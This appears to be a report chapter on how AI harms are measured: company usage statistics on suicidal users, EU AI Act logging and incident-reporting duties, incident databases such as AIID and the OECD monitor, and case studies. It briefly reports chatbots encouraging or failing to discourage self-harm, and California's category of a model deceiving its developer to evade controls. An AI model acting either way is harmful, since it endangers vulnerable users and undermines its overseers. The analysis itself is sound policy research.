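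For suicide, the two columns use different definitions. OpenAI counted users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while its message count also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people in one week. The total over a year could be much higher, because different people will have a crisis in different weeks. The weekly figure does not show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, and some may have found it helpful.

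To judge the chatbot, an overseer would need to know how often it answered these people badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had made answers that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm 65% less common in real use, but it didn't publish the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and ten times as many people would have got a bad answer in the first case. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can greatly change the results.

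Without usage reports, nobody outside OpenAI would have known that about a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats. No collection of lawsuits could have revealed that number. Usage reports also protect users far better than published transcripts would. But outsiders can't check a reported percentage the way a family can check a transcript against the original. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the researcher Anka Reuel said of company usage data in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026).

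### Logs under the EU AI Act

EU law will require some systems to keep records that an authority could use for such checks. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events throughout its life that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can demand them from the provider. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the time of each use and the people who checked the result. It specifies much less for other systems.

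Lawmakers postponed these duties to December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The duties won't cover most chatbot conversations, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The Act therefore wouldn't have required OpenAI to log conversations like Adam Raine's, however dangerous they became.

The logs could be much more useful for the invented immigration office if they recorded each file's place in the queue and whether it contained translated documents. But Article 12 doesn't clearly require the office to record translations. And if an applicant waits eight months before complaining, the office may have already deleted the relevant logs.

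Keeping all conversations for longer could harm users' privacy. In May 2025 a federal court in a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The users had good reason to expect that nobody would read those chats again. Conversations with a chatbot can be as private as a diary, which is an argument for short retention periods and for giving people an easy way to export their own records.

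### Access for outside researchers

Some researchers have built their own collections. One of these, WildChat, contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Anyone can check a study based on WildChat, but its users aren't typical. For instance, Tamkin and colleagues found that it contained many requests for image-generation prompts.

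In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR, design their own studies of its usage data. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company acknowledged that its analyses often answer its own questions rather than those of outside researchers. Anthropic released the aggregate results and believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

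The groups had more freedom than readers of a usage report, and they did their own analysis. But Anthropic ran its own software to collect the data for them, paid for those runs and reviewed every group summary before sharing it. It again left out business customers. The review protects users' privacy, and there is no sign that Anthropic used it to hide anything. Still, the researchers depended on the company for the sample, the software and permission to continue, so a company that expected embarrassing results could decline to take part.

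Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed that governments collect information on how people use AI systems and connect it with reports of incidents and effects. The Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms, offers a model for compulsory access. A similar rule for chatbots could let researchers read a sample of conversations in a secure setting and compare their judgements with the company's.

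If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, researchers would have to examine about 67,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 of them, which would be slow and very intrusive. They could instead read conversations that the company's software had flagged, but they would miss any cases the software had missed. A workable compromise might be to combine flagged conversations with a smaller random sample, and to invite users and families to donate their histories.

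Courts have shown that large samples are possible. In the same copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The lawyers wanted to search them for copied news articles, and the court's confidentiality rules bar them from sharing the conversations with researchers who study suicide or delusions.

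## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Unlike most of the records described so far, an incident record exists only because someone noticed a harm, or a near miss, and connected it to AI. Two public collections hold such records from around the world. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Nobody has to report to either. Laws in the EU and California now require some companies to report serious incidents, but to officials, not the public.

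### What counts as an incident

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI need not be the main cause, and the editors don't decide whether an allegation is true. They classify a weakness that has not yet harmed anyone as an "issue".

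The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If AI could plausibly cause such harm but hasn't, the event is a "hazard". If a warehouse robot swings towards a worker and a colleague cuts the power just in time, AIID would count this as an incident, while the OECD would probably count it as a hazard.

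AIID relies on people to find its material. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AIID had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Its coverage therefore depends heavily on what those contributors read. The OECD collects its material automatically. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and summarize each incident or hazard from up to three articles.

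The two databases also merge reports differently. AIID editors attach every article about an event to one incident number, along with any later lawsuit, recall or fine. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death reported in May, a lawsuit in August and a settlement in January would be one incident in AIID but could become three in the monitor.

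*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, after adding 148 in three months. The OECD's monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September. That total is more than ten times as large, but it doesn't represent ten times as many harms, because more than a third of the monitor's entries were hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked a few months earlier.

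### Naming the model, developer and deployer

The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the people harmed and the "implicated systems", where editors name the model or product. Editors must not guess the developer from the style of an output or a company's market share. This rule is sensible, but one faulty model could be behind dozens of entries that don't name it. Older entries may also lack the system's name because editors don't have to research it again when they update an entry.

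AIID uses "deployer" more broadly than the EU AI Act does. When hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, for example, the database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, therefore had a language model reread each record and its articles to identify providers and deployers under the Act's definitions. A second model repeated part of the work. The two models agreed less on deployers (0.66 to 0.84) than on providers (0.86 to 0.92), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so it can be hard to tell who was using a system even from the articles.

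The OECD describes fields for the type and severity of harm, the country, the industry and the people affected, but doesn't mention any for the model, developer or deployer. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIID with AIAAIC, a third public database, and found only six compatible fields. AIID had no fields for the country or sector affected, and AIAAIC didn't record the harmed parties in the way AIID did. A researcher comparing harm to patients in different countries would have found part of the information in each.

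### How little the databases overlap

Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. About 68% of them came only from the OECD's monitor. Some of the 9,001 are probably duplicates, because the model that matched the records had to keep two records separate whenever a match was uncertain. The databases may therefore overlap more than these figures show.

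Mengesha and colleagues compared AIID and the monitor by searching both for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. AIID's 12 matches were six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader stories. One of the broader stories was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a single entry can cover one person or many thousands.

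### Why counts mislead

Suppose Tool A has 30 incidents in 300 million uses and Tool B has 6 in 6 million. A has five times as many incidents, but B's rate of one per million uses is ten times A's rate of one per 10 million. A regulator might still look at A first because it has harmed more people, but someone choosing between the two should worry more about B.

Unequal reporting can distort the comparison further. If A is a famous chatbot and B is obscure office software, the press might hear about half of A's incidents but only one in ten of B's. Each would then have a true total of 60 incidents, and B's rate would be 50 times A's.

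To give the chatbot cases a denominator, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans sought support over suicide or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations with a bad answer rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about a third. Anyone who looked only at the number of incidents would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

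These estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and they probably overstate how often chatbots answered badly, because the figures for bad answers came from especially difficult conversations. The researchers calculated only a 59% probability that use had grown while the danger per conversation had fallen.

Press attention can push the incident count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that journalists report more incidents when AI is in fashion, but may lose interest in each one as AI becomes routine. It says the second effect is probably much stronger. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI investment, so the decline doesn't show that AI has become safer.

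Many harms never reach a journalist. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and get that record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If only half of the remaining incidents passed each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

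Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on an AI product rarely produces a single event to report. None of the incidents included a child's own account.

### Reports that companies must make

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Time limit | What the public gets |
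|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No required publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No required publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

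Article 73 covers serious incidents as defined in the AI Act, such as deaths and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The AI can be an indirect cause, as when a doctor relies on a wrong result and harms a patient. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

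The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect the search for causes. A deployer that notices a serious incident must also inform the provider and the authorities. But the time limits start only when someone becomes aware of the incident. If the immigration office never compared its files with and without translations, it would have nothing to report, however long the applicants waited.

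Companies probably don't have to report under Article 73 yet. The duty, like registration in the EU database, depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and those have been postponed until at least December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, as published by the Future of Life Institute, doesn't expressly postpone Article 73 itself, which was due to apply from August 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how to apply the article. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but no final version appears to be public. The draft is meant to avoid duplicate reports. Banks, for example, already report major computer failures under another EU law. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, they would have to report separately under the AI Act only for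 incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

The Digital Omnibus also changed who receives some incident reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), reports go to the AI Office if the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The same applies to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. The immigration office built its ranking on an outside company's model, so its reports would still go to a national authority.

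The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm happened. If a hiring system from a provider based in Ireland discriminated against applicants in Portugal, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) doesn't mention the Portuguese one.

Article 55 already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for them in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice in which companies were asked for the chain of events, a root cause analysis and, as far as possible, a description of the outputs that led to the incident. Public databases rarely include any of this. MIT publishes a list of possible causes for each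 AIID incident, but a language model infers them from the database's public reports.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Its "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a frontier model or loss of control over it, and harm from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. They also include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, as in the Raine case, would probably not qualify. In the EU, a similar death could lead to a report under Article 55, because the duty covers the model even when the chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

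The public will therefore still learn about most incidents from journalists, courts and victims. Regulators should get better evidence about causes, but for far fewer incidents. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the EU's reports will go to different bodies with no duty to combine them. But Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents, so the Commission could combine those reports.

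### A punctured can in an Amazon warehouse

On 5 December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. The fumes sent 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition, and 30 more were treated at the scene. News outlets reported the accident and then the official finding that "an automated machine" had accidentally pierced the can. The accident became one of the first entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

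Allmendinger and colleagues compared the entry with Amazon's reports to investors. American companies must disclose risks that could matter to investors, but neither the annual report before the accident nor the one after it mentioned any harm from AI. One accident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size.

The articles behind the entry don't name the machine's maker, and the official finding, as quoted there, doesn't explain why the machine hit the can. An investigator would need the machine's movement and maintenance logs, the warehouse's rules for storing pressurised cans, and evidence of where the can was at the time. A software fault, a badly packed shelf and a dropped can would each need a different remedy. Without those records, it is unclear how much AI had to do with the accident.

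Some incidents lead to a documented repair. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Databases can record such responses only if they become public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) has the same limitation because it classifies responses to incidents from 9,705 news articles, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would look as if it had done nothing.

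### Patterns in groups of incidents

A regulator can find a fault by comparing incidents that each look ordinary. In August 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after identifying 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Each crash could have been the fault of one inattentive driver, but together they raised the question of whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls. NHTSA could also demand data from Tesla, which readers of a news database can't do.

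Researchers sometimes find a pattern in errors too small to be incidents. One AIID entry comes from a Stanford study of speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the programs had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. No one could have discovered this disparity from a few wrong words in a transcript. Yet under AIID's current guide, editors should treat a statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident if the source identifies no particular events. A study showing that the immigration office ranked translated files lower might therefore not be listed as an incident until someone identified the applicants affected.

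Large collections of incidents also show which harms companies tend to leave out of their disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after the event. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These figures tend to overstate disclosure, because a general sentence about "inaccuracies" could count as a match.

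In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann used AIID reports to identify six mechanisms by which harm comes about. A regulator could use such a list to decide what to ask a company about its safeguards. But the number of cases under each mechanism doesn't show which is most common, because the press and AIID's contributors selected the cases.
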